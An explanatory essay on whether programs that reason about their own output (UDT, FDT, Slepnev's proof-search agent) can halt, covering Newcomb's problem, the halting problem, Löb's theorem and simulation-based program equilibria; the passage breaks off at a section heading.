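# Can a program that reasons about its own output halt? Self-reference, computability and logical-counterfactual decision theories

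## What does it mean for a program to choose by reasoning about its own output?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. Most decision theory treats the agent as separate from the situation it faces. Each available action leads to an outcome, and the best choice is the action with the best outcome. Since about 2009, a small group of researchers, many of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has studied agents that are computer programs contained in a larger program, which is the situation they face. Updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) are both part of this work. An agent following either theory considers what would follow if its own algorithm returned each possible answer, then returns the answer with the best consequences.

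Such a program has to reason about the result of a computation it has not yet finished. It is not obvious whether anyone can write one, whether it would halt (finish after finitely many steps and return an answer), or what it could prove or believe about its own output before it finishes. Computability theory (the mathematics of what programs can compute) and mathematical logic settle only some of these questions.

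### An agent inside its world

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the difficulty with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he can treat as a function f from button presses to results. He can then follow the usual recipe, "pick the a that maximises f(a)". Emmy is part of the environment she is trying to improve, and she will take only one action. She isn't given a function from her actions to results, so she has to find one before she can use the recipe.

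Some years earlier, Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, had expressed the same problem in a few lines of code. The agent program, agent(), returns a value representing an action. The world program, world(), calls agent() and returns the utility, a number that measures how well things turned out for the agent. Both programs are deterministic, and agent() has access to the source code of both. The designer doesn't know in advance which world agent() will face, and wants it to make world() return as high a number as possible across many different worlds.

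Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, fits this mould well. A predictor sets out two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take the opaque box alone, and nothing if the predictor expected the agent to take both. The agent then takes either the opaque box (answer 1) or both boxes (answer 2). If the predictor works by running the agent's own code, the whole story comes to this:

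```
def world():
    prediction = agent()
    choice = agent()
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    if choice == 1:
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

The program calls agent() twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice. Both calls return the same value because agent() is deterministic, so an agent that returns 1 gets 1,000,000 and one that returns 2 gets 1,000. The other two payoffs, 1,001,000 and 0, would require the prediction to differ from the choice, which cannot happen.

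Assuming perfect prediction keeps the code short, but the problem does not depend on it. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a predictor that is 99% accurate. If the prediction tracks the agent's answer with that accuracy, the expected value is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

The Prisoner's Dilemma between copies has the same structure. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, consider two identical deterministic agents, each of which must cooperate (C) or defect (D) without communicating. As a world program, from the point of view of one of them:

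```
def world():
    me = agent()
    other = agent()
    if me == "D" and other == "C": return 3
    if me == "C" and other == "C": return 2
    if me == "D" and other == "D": return 1
    return 0
```

Causal decision theory, the standard theory in the academic literature, evaluates an action by changing it and its effects while holding everything else fixed. The agent's move doesn't cause the copy's move, so a causal reasoner assigns a fixed probability p that the copy cooperates. Cooperation then has an expected value of 2p, and defection has an expected value of 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Defection is better by 1 whatever p is. Both copies reason this way, so both defect and get 1 each. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that many decision theorists consider defection rational here. They think the calculation wrongly includes two payoffs, 3 and 0, that the set-up makes impossible. Without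 those, the comparison is between 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

It is odd to call either program a decision problem. Neither world() takes any input, so the text of each already determines its single return value. The agent is only one part of the calculation that produces this value, and can't change it the way a player changes the state of a game. Whatever "control" means here has to be compatible with that.

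One way to try to get Emmy's missing function is to replace every call to agent() with a constant and run the resulting program. This works on the two programs above, where the constants 1 and "C" score best. But suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs agent2(), a program with a different text that always returns the same value as agent(). The substitution then changes the choice but not the prediction. Whatever value one assumes for agent2(), answer 2 scores exactly 1,000 more than answer 1. An agent that relies on the substitution therefore takes both boxes, and since agent2() returns the same value, the opaque box is empty. A causal reasoner makes the same calculation. To avoid this result, the agent has to work out that agent2() and agent() return the same value, a mathematical fact that isn't marked in the program text.

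### What UDT and FDT tell the agent to compute

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, gave the first statement of what became UDT. He described an agent that has its own source code S and a string X encoding all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output string Y. Answering "run S" doesn't help, because the question is what S ought to be. Dai proposed that the agent consider the consequences of S returning Y on input X instead of some alternative Z. He distinguished computational consequences from logical ones. Computational consequences arise in any program that calls S on X, since it receives Y and one can trace the difference through the rest of its run. Logical consequences arise in programs that call a different but equivalent subroutine, as in the case of agent2().

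McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the proposal out with exact definitions. The agent cares about a list of programs P₁, P₂, and so on, which stand for the ways the world might be. A sequence E gives one possible execution history for each program, and U(E) is the utility of that sequence. A function M, the "mathematical intuition", takes an input X, a possible output Y and a sequence E, and returns the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on X. The agent computes, for every Y,

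EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E), summed over all E,

and returns the Y with the highest total. Dai later revised the scheme so that the agent chooses a whole policy at once. A policy is a mapping f from every possible input to an output. The revised agent finds the f with the highest value of Σ M(f, E) · U(E) before looking at any input, and afterwards it simply returns f(X).

The word "updateless" refers to this order of events. Counterfactual mugging, one of Dai's examples, shows the difference it makes. An agent starts with $100 and somebody tosses a fair coin. On heads, the agent is asked for the $100. On tails, it gets $10,000 if a predictor concludes that it would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses money, but a UDT agent still pays because it judges the policy from before the toss. With an accurate predictor, a policy of paying leaves the agent with $0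 or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way.

UDT in this form is fully specified except for M, and nearly all the difficulty is in M. Dai assumed that the agent had some subroutine for forming beliefs about the consequences of its output, and he listed how to handle mathematical uncertainty as an open problem. McAllister's definitions require only that M's probabilities be nonnegative and sum to 1.

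Yudkowsky and Soares arrived at FDT through a comparison with causal decision theory. They imagine two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator causes the other to display 7336, yet anyone who reads one display can infer the other. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. A twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends in this way on the agent's decision function, and so does a predictor with an accurate model of the agent. For each action a, the FDT agent supposes that its decision function returns a, changes everything that subjunctively depends on the function's output, holds the rest fixed, and computes the expected utility. It then returns the action with the highest expected utility.

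In Yudkowsky and Soares's formal version, the agent has a probability distribution P and a graph G. The graph has a node for the output of the FDT algorithm on these very inputs, with arrows from that node to whatever depends on it. The agent sets the node to each action in turn and follows the arrows. Yudkowsky and Soares had wanted a more general operation that would take any logical sentence and return the probabilities that would hold if the sentence were true, but they wrote that it was unclear how to define one, so they treat G as given. They consider how an agent could construct G to be perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. Soares and Fallenstein had already described some of what this would involve. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm when somebody has written it in another programming language or disguised it, and handle an opponent who copies its move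 80% of the time and does the reverse otherwise.

The differences between UDT and FDT matter little for most computability questions. The published equations for FDT range over single actions, though Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that ranges over policies, as Dai's revision of UDT does. Whether these are the right theories of rational choice is a separate dispute. For example, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that an agent who can see into both of Newcomb's boxes ought to take both, even if one-boxers end up richer.

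### Supposing that the program returns something else

Suppose that agent() returns 1. Then the sentence "agent() returns 2" is false in the same way that "6288 + 1048 = 7337" is false. An ordinary counterfactual, such as "if the train had been late, she would have missed the meeting", describes a course of events that could have happened. But there is no possible course of events in which a fixed deterministic program returns something other than its actual output. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible. A counterpossible about what would follow if a fixed computation returned a different output is also called a logical counterfactual.

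The standard ways of handling "if" fail on such claims. In classical logic, "A implies B" is true whenever A is false, so a false statement about the agent's output implies everything. A comment under Slepnev's post gives an example where this leads to a bad decision. Let world() return 1,000 if agent() returns 1, and 5 otherwise. Suppose the agent believes "if agent() returns 1, then world() returns 1" and "if agent() returns 2, then world() returns 5". It returns 2 and gets 5 instead of 1,000. Both beliefs are then true, the first only because agent() did not return 1. Requiring an agent's beliefs to be true therefore does not rule out bad decisions.

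Conditional probability has a similar problem. The probability of B given A is P(A and B) divided by P(A). Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent certain it will not take an action gives that action probability 0, so the formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined.

Yudkowsky and Soares find that an agent gains nothing by supposing that it runs a different program instead of supposing that its own program returned something different. Running a different program is at least possible, but the predictor in Newcomb's problem has a model of the program the agent actually runs. If the agent imagines running another program and leaves the predictor unchanged, its choice is no longer linked to the prediction. To keep the link, the agent has to imagine the predictor predicting as though the actual program behaved like the substitute, which is the original impossible supposition.

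Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is presumably impossible. This is some evidence that such reasoning can be done, but it gives no procedure a program could follow. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning is FDT's main drawback relative to causal decision theory.

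Slepnev's post shows that one can prove, from the text of the Newcomb world program alone and without looking inside agent(), that if agent() returns 1 then world() returns 1,000,000, and that if agent() returns 2 then world() returns 1,000. Both conditionals are true, although one has a false "if" clause. This does no harm as long as the agent has not proved the clause false. Slepnev's agent program searches proofs up to some maximum length for theorems of this form, then takes the action with the highest proven payoff. The approach depends on the agent not knowing its own output too early, so what a program can find out about itself matters a great deal.

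### No program decides halting

An agent program that never halts is worthless, because world() waits for agent() and so never returns a utility. No general test exists for whether a program halts. The short proof below follows the University of Strathclyde's *The Undecidability of the Halting Problem*.

Suppose that somebody had written halts(p, x), a program that always returns an answer, and that returns true if program p halts on input x and false if it does not. One could then write:

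```
def spoiler(x):
    if halts(x, x):
        loop forever
    else:
        return true
```

When spoiler runs on its own source code, it loops forever if halts(spoiler, spoiler) returns true and returns at once if that call returns false. Either answer is wrong, so no such program as halts exists.

The proof depends on the requirement that halts always return an answer. Without that requirement, we could run p on x and return true if it stops. This procedure would confirm every case of halting but never return an answer for the rest. The theorem rules out a single program that answers correctly for every program and input, but we can still prove that particular programs halt. For example, both world programs above halt if agent() does.

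Deciding what a program returns is no easier than deciding whether it halts. Suppose a program could decide whether any given program ever returns 1. We could then decide whether p halts on x by writing a new program that runs p on x and then returns 1, and checking whether the new program returns 1. Halting is undecidable, so an agent cannot have a subroutine that correctly reports the utility of every world program.

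### Having the source code without knowing the output

UDT, FDT and Slepnev's set-up all give the agent access to its own source code. The logician Stephen Kleene showed in 1938 that this is possible, with what is now called the second recursion theorem. For any program Q with two inputs, there is a program p with one input such that, for every y, running p on y gives the same result as running Q on the pair (p, y). A program can therefore use its own full text as data, even though containing that text would seem to require a program longer than itself.

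To use the theorem, a designer writes Q to take the agent's source code as its first input. The theorem then provides a program that behaves exactly like Q with that program's own source code as the first input. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, this works even in a programming language with no built-in command for a program to read its own code.

To construct a program p that runs Q on its own source text, let fix(s, z) be the program obtained from a two-input program with source text s by permanently setting its first input to z. Let t be the source text of the program T defined by T(x, y) = Q(fix(x, x), y), and let p = fix(t, t). Running p on y means running T on (t, y), which means running Q on (fix(t, t), y), and fix(t, t) is p. The program stores only a template and rebuilds its whole text from it, a technique programmers call quining. The same technique lets an agent and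 its world contain references to each other. The designer gives agent() the text of world() with a gap where agent() belongs, and agent() fills the gap with the source code it has rebuilt.

In the theorem, "the same result" includes the case where neither side halts. Kleene's construction gives a program its own text but does not guarantee that the program will halt.

An agent can have a program's source code without knowing its output. A few lines of code can search the even numbers above 2 in order for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if they find it. The program is easy to read, but nobody knows whether it halts, because that depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. The source code of a deterministic program with no input determines what it returns, but learning what that is still takes a computation or a proof. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this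 gap when they call the self-reference in FDT "harmless". The agent needs a name for the output of its own algorithm, and it can have the name without knowing the value. The Goldbach program also shows that an agent may have every relevant fact about the code and still be uncertain in a way that no observation of the outside world would resolve.

### Proof, and what a proof system can prove about itself

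A program can also learn about a computation by proving things about it. This requires a proof system, a fixed set of axioms and rules whose proofs a program can check mechanically. The usual choice is Peano Arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe the natural numbers under addition and multiplication and include the principle of induction. PA's sentences are only about numbers, but one can encode a program's text, or the record of a finished run, as a number, so "agent() returns 1" can be written as a sentence of arithmetic. Whenever a program halts and returns a value, PA proves that it does, because a step-by-step record of the run can serve as the proof.

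A sentence is provable in PA if some proof of it exists, however long. A program can search for one by listing all proofs in order of length and stopping when it reaches a proof of the sentence. This program halts exactly when the sentence is provable, so asking whether a sentence is provable is the same as asking whether this program halts. No program can answer that question correctly for every sentence.

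PA is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property. For example, if PA is consistent, adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" gives a system that is still consistent but unsound, because the new axiom is false. Nearly all mathematicians take PA to be sound. If it is, some true sentences have no proof in it. Otherwise PA would prove every true sentence of the form "program p does not halt on x", and a program could decide halting, which is impossible, by running p on x while searching for such a proof. Either the run would halt or the search would find a proof.

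Somebody who trusts PA accepts, for any sentence P, that if PA proves P then P is true. One might expect PA to prove these conditionals as well. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that it does so only where they are redundant. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves "if P is provable, then P", then PA already proves P. With □P for "P is provable", the theorem in symbols is

□(□P → P) → □P.

A comment on *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* uses the sentence 2 + 2 = 5 as its example. PA proves that 2 + 2 is not 5, so within PA, "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5" is equivalent to "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable". If PA proved this statement, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 2 + 2 = 5 and be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that 2 + 2 = 5 is unprovable, even though it is. Since an inconsistent system proves every sentence, this means PA cannot prove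 its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Finding a proof of a sentence usually has no effect on whether the sentence is true. A sentence about the output of agent() can be an exception, because agent() may respond to a proof by returning the value that makes the sentence true. Its designer can therefore write the code so that PA does prove "if P is provable, then P" for some sentence P. By Löb's theorem, PA then also proves P, whether or not the designer wanted it to. According to the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire, so many MIRI papers cite this 1955 theorem because of this kind of self-reference, in which an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. MIRI's *New report* (2015) reproduces his explanation.

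## What happens when a program runs itself to learn its own output?

The most direct way for agent() to find out what it returns is to run its own code and look at the result. Kleene's theorem supplies the code, so a designer can easily write this:

```
def agent():
    x = agent()
    return respond(x)
```

Here respond() stands for whatever the program does with the answer. Suppose agent() halts after T steps. It begins with a complete run of agent(), which also takes T steps because the program is deterministic and takes no input. Returning a value then takes at least one more step, so T would have to be at least T + 1, which is impossible for a finite number. The program therefore never halts, even if respond() ignores x. On a real computer it would run out of memory and crash, because every unfinished call takes up some memory.

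Running the code through an interpreter doesn't help, since each simulated step takes at least one real step. Saving the results of earlier calls doesn't help either, because no call ever finishes. agent() also can't run world() to see what utility comes out, because world() calls agent() and each would have to take longer than the other. The same problem arises between two players. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues) describes simulating the other player as a natural-seeming strategy, but notes that two programs that do this produce an infinite regress.

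The argument applies only to literal execution. A program may be able to prove what it returns without going through every step. It can also run a different program that returns the same value, as long as that program does not run agent() in turn. In that case, the other program is the one that makes the decision.

### The contrarian program

Suppose that agent() gets its forecast from a subroutine, predict(), which takes a program's source code and returns the value that the program will return. It doesn't matter how predict() works. The following program defeats it:

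```
def contrarian():
    if predict(contrarian) == 1:
        return 2
    return 1
```

contrarian() returns 2 if predict(contrarian) returns 1, and returns 1 if predict(contrarian) returns anything else. The forecast is wrong in both cases. If predict() never returns, neither does contrarian(). So a predictor that contrarian() can call cannot both halt and correctly predict contrarian()'s output. The spoiler program in the proof about halting works the same way.

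An outside observer can still predict what contrarian() returns. If predict() takes a million steps and returns 1, anybody who runs contrarian() for slightly more than a million steps will see it return 2. Each halting predictor fails on the contrarian program that contains it, but some other predictor can get that program right. The argument also assumes a definite forecast, so it need not apply to a predictor that may randomise its answer.

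An agent program that forecasts its own action before choosing may then contradict the forecast. If the code that runs after the forecast can return 2 when the forecast is 1, the designer cannot guarantee that the forecast is right.

### Running a program and solving an equation

The self-running program above returns respond(x), where x is its own output. Any value it returned would have to satisfy x = f(x), with f short for respond. A value that satisfies this equation is called a fixed point of f. With two actions there are only four possible functions f:

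| f(1) | f(2) | Effect of f | Solutions of x = f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | always gives 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | always gives 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | repeats x | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 1 | reverses x | none |

Running the program gives no answer in any of the four cases, unless the language computes values only when they are needed. In such a language, the program would halt when f is constant, because f then never uses x. Solving the equation is easier. If f halts, a program can compute f(1) and f(2) and check which outputs equal their inputs.

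The equation has a single solution only when f is constant. When f returns x unchanged, both forecasts are self-fulfilling and the equation gives no reason to prefer either. Similarly, if two programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma each copy the other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy their equations. If each designer picks a solution by a private rule, one program may cooperate while the other defects, which does not satisfy the equations. LaVictoire and colleagues object to an earlier proposal to find fixed points of the players' strategies. They write that many interesting cases have several fixed points or none, so the proposal does not amount to an algorithm.

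*Breaking Newcomb's Problem with Non-Halting states* (Slimepriestess, 2022) describes Marion, an agent facing Newcomb's problem for whom f reverses x. Marion takes both boxes if she predicts that both contain money, and only the opaque box if she predicts that just one does. If her answer is 1 (the opaque box alone), that box is full, so her rules tell her to answer 2 (both boxes). If her answer is 2, the opaque box is empty, so her rules tell her to answer 1. Slimepriestess concludes that this reasoning never halts if Marion and the predictor are equally good at predicting each other.

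Slimepriestess then adds a third rule, under which Marion takes the opaque box alone if the first two rules produce a non-halting state. With this rule she gets $1,000,000. A commenter objected that no general method can tell an infinite loop from a very long finite one, though a time limit approximates it. In Marion's case a simple check would do. If a deterministic program calls itself with the same input as a call still in progress, it will never finish, and a program can keep a list of its unfinished calls. (The check misses loops in which the input keeps changing.)

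The same commenter also objects that the third rule presupposes some way of finding the best fallback, and this objection seems to me harder to answer. Slimepriestess chose the fallback by thinking about Newcomb's problem from outside, and the simulation showed only that it would not finish.

### Smaller inputs and default answers

Programs call themselves all the time without looping. The usual method is to give each call a smaller input than the last, and to fix the answer for the smallest input in advance. For a self-simulating agent, the input can be the number of levels of simulation still allowed:

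```
def agent(n):
    if n == 0:
        return default
    return f(agent(n - 1))
```

This halts after n + 1 calls whenever f halts. However, agent(n) obtains the output of agent(n − 1), a different computation whose output may differ from its own. The program starts from the default answer and applies f to it n times. If f is constant, the simulated answer matches the real one from n = 2 onwards. If f returns x unchanged, the action is always the default. If f reverses x, the simulated answer is always wrong, and the action alternates as n increases, without ever settling. With a default of 1, for example, the program returns 1 for n = 10 and 2 for n = 11.

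A time limit works in a similar way. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for at most one second, copies the opponent's move if it gets one, and otherwise defects. When two BudgetBots meet, each simulates the other, which starts a simulation of its own, and so on. The outermost timer started first, so it runs out first, and both programs defect. A commenter on the post suggests a fixed budget of computation steps that each program shares with the simulations it starts, so that the budget shrinks at every level and the recursion has to end.

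If other programs can read the depth counter, they can also use it to distinguish simulations from the real game. Suppose a program in the Prisoner's Dilemma simulates its opponent to a depth of 10, cooperates by default at depth 0 and otherwise copies the simulated move. An opponent that receives the counter can cooperate whenever the counter is below 10 and defect when it is 10. The opponent then cooperates in every simulation and defects in the real game.

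### Stopping at random

Caspar Oesterheld, a game theory researcher, found a way to end the recursion without a counter. In the game he studied, each player submits a program, each program receives the other's source code, and the programs' outputs are the moves. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player would gain by submitting a different one. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004 and showed that players can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma if both submit a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. Comparing two texts always finishes, so no loop arises, but one extra space in either text makes both programs defect.

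Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that cooperates with some small probability ε and otherwise does what its opponent does against it:

```
def fair(opponent):
    if random() < epsilon:
        return "C"
    return opponent(fair)
```

When two copies meet, each call stops immediately with probability ε and otherwise makes exactly one more call. The chance that the chain continues past n calls is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows, so the program halts with probability 1, although an endless chain is possible. For ε = 0.05, the chance of getting past 20 calls is about 36%, and past 100 calls about 0.6%.

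The first call always happens, and each call leads to another with probability 1 − ε, so the average number of calls is 1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … = 1/ε, or 20 for ε = 0.05. In an interview with Oesterheld, the podcaster Daniel Filan gives (1 − ε)/ε, or 19, because he leaves out the first call (Filan (2026), in *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*).

The running-time argument doesn't apply here because each call draws a new random number, so an inner call doesn't have to repeat the outer one and can finish sooner. The innermost call returns C and every call outside it returns the same answer, so two copies of the program always cooperate.

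Random stopping also removes the spare solution. Let c be the probability that the program cooperates with a copy of itself. Then c = ε + (1 − ε)c. If ε is 0, the equation reduces to c = c, and every value fits. For any ε above 0, the only solution is c = 1. Oesterheld compares the program with tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

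Does it pay to submit something else against this program? Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when one player defects against a cooperator. With these numbers, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. Suppose that a rival program cooperates with probability p. A simulated run of the rival has the same input as the real one, so the rival can't behave better in simulation than in the game, as it could with a visible counter. Oesterheld's program therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and the rival's expected payoff is

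1 + 3(ε + (1 − ε)p) − p = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

This increases with p as long as ε is below 2/3, so full cooperation is the best reply and earns 3. The result agrees with Oesterheld's theorem that two such programs form an equilibrium when neither ε exceeds 2/3 and at least one is above 0. He also shows that his program cooperates with several programs that cooperate only when they find a suitable proof about their opponent.

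A smaller ε makes the program harder to exploit but also makes it run longer. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates by mistake with probability ε, so when ε is 0.05 it averages 0.95 while the defector averages 1.15. Filan finds it wasteful for two copies to call each other for so long only to return the answer they started with. Oesterheld agrees, and suggests that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern, draw the recursion depth at random and skip the calls. That would again replace running the program with reasoning about it.

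### Three players

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows why the obvious extension to three players fails. In that extension, each program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the others. Each call then starts 2(1 − ε) further calls on average, and each of those does the same. For ε = 0.05 the factor is 1.9, so the expected number of calls at the tenth level is about 613.

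Let h be the probability that a call eventually halts. It halts if it stops at once, or if it starts two simulations and both of them halt. Since the simulations draw separate random numbers,

h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

The probability of halting is the smaller of the two solutions, h = 1 and h = ε/(1 − ε). This is because the probability of halting without any simulation is ε, and applying the formula repeatedly, to allow one more level each time, gives values that rise towards the smaller solution and never pass it. If ε is below one half, the smaller solution is ε/(1 − ε), so with ε = 0.05 the program halts only about 5% of the time. If ε is one half or more, the program halts with probability 1. At exactly one half the expected number of calls is still infinite, because each level contributes one call on average. Above one half it is finite, but the program then ignores the other players more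 than half the time. The threshold rises with more players, since a program that simulates k opponents halts with probability 1 only if ε is at least 1 − 1/k.

Simulating one opponent chosen at random avoids the branching, and in some games this is enough. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which it sustains cooperation for ε up to 1/3. It fails when a program has to punish the right player. In another of their games, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can punish only by taking 3 from one of them and giving it to the other. If player 1's program simulates player 2 and gets a defection, player 2's program may itself have simulated player 3, got a defection, and defected as punishment, so player 1 cannot tell which of them defected first.

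Cooper and colleagues propose making all the simulations stop together. They treat a random program as a deterministic program whose input includes an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. They first suppose that all players receive the same list. Each program finds T, the number of entries before the first one below ε. If T is 0, the program returns an opening move. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, including itself, on shortened lists, with the first number removed, then the first two, and so on up to the first T. With ε = 0.05 and a list that begins 0.71, 0.33, 0.02, T is 2. The simulated programs receive lists beginning with 0.33 or 0.02, so for them T is 1 or 0.

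This is again recursion on a smaller input, but the starting size is random. Every chain of calls ends after at most T levels. A simulated program receives only the rest of the list, with no record of how many numbers its caller removed, so it cannot detect that it is being simulated. The result resembles a repeated game with T earlier rounds, and a program can respond to the whole history of play instead of a single move.

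A program that halts with probability 1 can still take a very long time to do so. Three such programs repeat one another's simulations and make 4ᵀ calls, where T is the number of earlier rounds. For ε = 0.05, the average T is 19, and 4¹⁹ is about 275 billion. But only three different simulations exist for each earlier round, or 57 when T is 19, so Cooper and colleagues have the programs store each result and reuse it. This makes the expected running time finite, whereas without storage it is infinite for small ε.

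With a shared list, these programs can sustain any combination of average payoffs that the players could jointly produce, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit that player to. Suppose three pirates play a game with 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two hire a lawyer, all three get 9 whatever the third does. Two pirates can therefore limit the third to 9, which is less than the 10 each gets when all cooperate, so full cooperation can be an equilibrium.

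Without a shared list, each program uses private random numbers and passes them to its own simulations. The programs still halt, but full cooperation among the pirates breaks down. Suppose pirate 1's program defects with probability 3/4, depending on a number just past the stopping point on its list. Within one run of another pirate's program, that number is the same in every simulation, so simulating more rounds doesn't make the program more likely to detect the defection. Each of the other two programs detects it with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other and of whether pirate 1 really defects.

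If both respond to a detected defection by hiring a lawyer, they do so together with probability 9/16, and pirate 1 then gets 9. Otherwise pirate 1 gets 14 for defecting or 10 for cooperating, which brings the average to 10.75. If they respond by defecting, pirate 1 averages about 10.66, because the rules pay the first two defectors in numerical order. Both averages exceed 10. Cooper and colleagues prove, under a mild condition on halting, that programs that use one another's code only by running it cannot sustain full cooperation in this game without shared randomness.

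Cooperation survives without a shared list in games where each player's payoff is the sum of separate contributions from every player's action, such as the game with the transfer of 3. In that game, a defector gains 5 but loses 6 whenever the other two programs detect the defection, so cooperation holds for ε below 1/6.

Shared randomness also requires some agreement in advance. When Filan raised this, Oesterheld accepted it as a drawback that his original program doesn't have. He said that programs with slightly different values of ε still halt, but no longer correspond neatly to repeated games.

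### What a simulation leaves out

Against a program that always cooperates, Oesterheld's two-player program also cooperates and gets 3, although it would get 4 by defecting. To do better, it would have to find out whether the opponent would still cooperate if Oesterheld's program defected. UDT and FDT tell an agent to answer questions like this, but a simulation does not answer them, because running opponent(fair) shows only what the opponent does against the program as it is.

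Filan told Oesterheld that he did not know how to specify a simulation against a version of his program that defects. Running the opponent against a different program that defects only tests how it responds to that program. Oesterheld replied that the question is better defined if programs can run one another but not read one another's code, because one could then replace every call the opponent makes to Filan's program with a fixed action. This substitution fails if the opponent runs its own rewritten copy of Filan's program, as it did with agent2() in Newcomb's problem.

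*A failed solution to open-source game theory* applies a version of the substitution to source code. The program takes its opponent's text, replaces each simulation of itself with C, and cooperates if the edited text can no longer return D. It recognises Oesterheld's program correctly without any nested simulation. But two copies defect against each other. Neither simulates its opponent, so the edit changes nothing, and each defaults to D because its analysis cannot determine what the other returns.

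## Can a program reason about its own output by proof and still halt?

Vladimir Slepnev's 2010 agent program searches for proofs of conditional sentences about its own output, such as the two about Newcomb's problem that follow from the text of world() alone. It never runs itself or the world. Soares and Fallenstein later discussed two ways to formalise reasoning about logically impossible choices, one using proof search and the other using graphs, as FDT does.

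### Slepnev's agent program

The designer of the agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* first picks a proof system, here PA, and a maximum proof length L. The program is then short:

```
def agent():
    best, action = -infinity, default
    for text in strings_up_to(L):
        if text proves "agent() == A implies world() == U" and U > best:
            best, action = U, A
    return action
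```

The agent goes through every string of at most L symbols and checks whether the string is a valid proof of a sentence of the form "if agent() returns A, then world() returns U", where A is one of the available actions. It remembers the theorem with the highest U so far and, at the end, returns the action from that theorem. In these sentences, agent() and world() stand for the full source text of the two programs, which agent() can rebuild by quining.

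The program halts because there are only finitely many strings to check and each check finishes. In *The Lengths of Proofs*, Pudlak (1998) treats the ability of a computer to check a proof in time polynomial in the proof's length as the one property that every formal notion of proof must have. The agent examines sentences that mention agent() and world() but never calls either function, so it avoids the endless recursion that a commenter on Slepnev's post expected in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of the agent. The commenter had assumed that the agent would simulate world(). The same commenter asked what happens if the search finds no suitable theorem. Slepnev suggested returning zero or a random action, which is what "default" does in the code above.

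Halting is not the same as finishing in a reasonable time. With an alphabet of k symbols, the number of strings of length at most L is

k + k² + … + k^L,

which is slightly more than k^L. Twenty symbols are enough to write PA's formulas. If L is 100, the program has to check about 1.3 × 10^130 strings. A computer that checked 10^18 strings a second would need about 4 × 10^104 years, and each extra symbol of length multiplies the time by 20. For comparison, Calude and Staiger (2022), in *Long and short proofs*, cite a crude estimate of 10^80 for the number of particles of ordinary matter in the universe.

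A limit of 100 is also far too low if the sentences have to contain the source text of agent(), because that text includes a proof checker. *Surprises in Logic* (Baez, 2016) reports the programmer Bruce Smith's estimate that a program to list and check PA proofs would take a few hundred lines of code, or a few thousand bytes after simple compression. With L at 3,000, there are about 10^3903 strings. A designer could shorten the sentences by adding abbreviations for the two programs to the proof system, but L would still have to be large enough for the reasoning in the proofs.

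Nobody knows whether a cleverer method than trying every string could find the same proofs quickly. Calude and Staiger recall a 1956 observation by Kurt Gödel that, in modern terms, concerns whether P = NP, the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If P = NP, a program could decide whether a statement has a proof of n symbols in a time that grows only as a power of n. Calude and Staiger add that such a program could still be too slow to use. Slepnev conceded in the thread that his agent is "completely impractical". He suggested that a more realistic agent might accept proofs from outside, for instance by reading books on game theory, and only have to check them.

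### Why the agent takes one box

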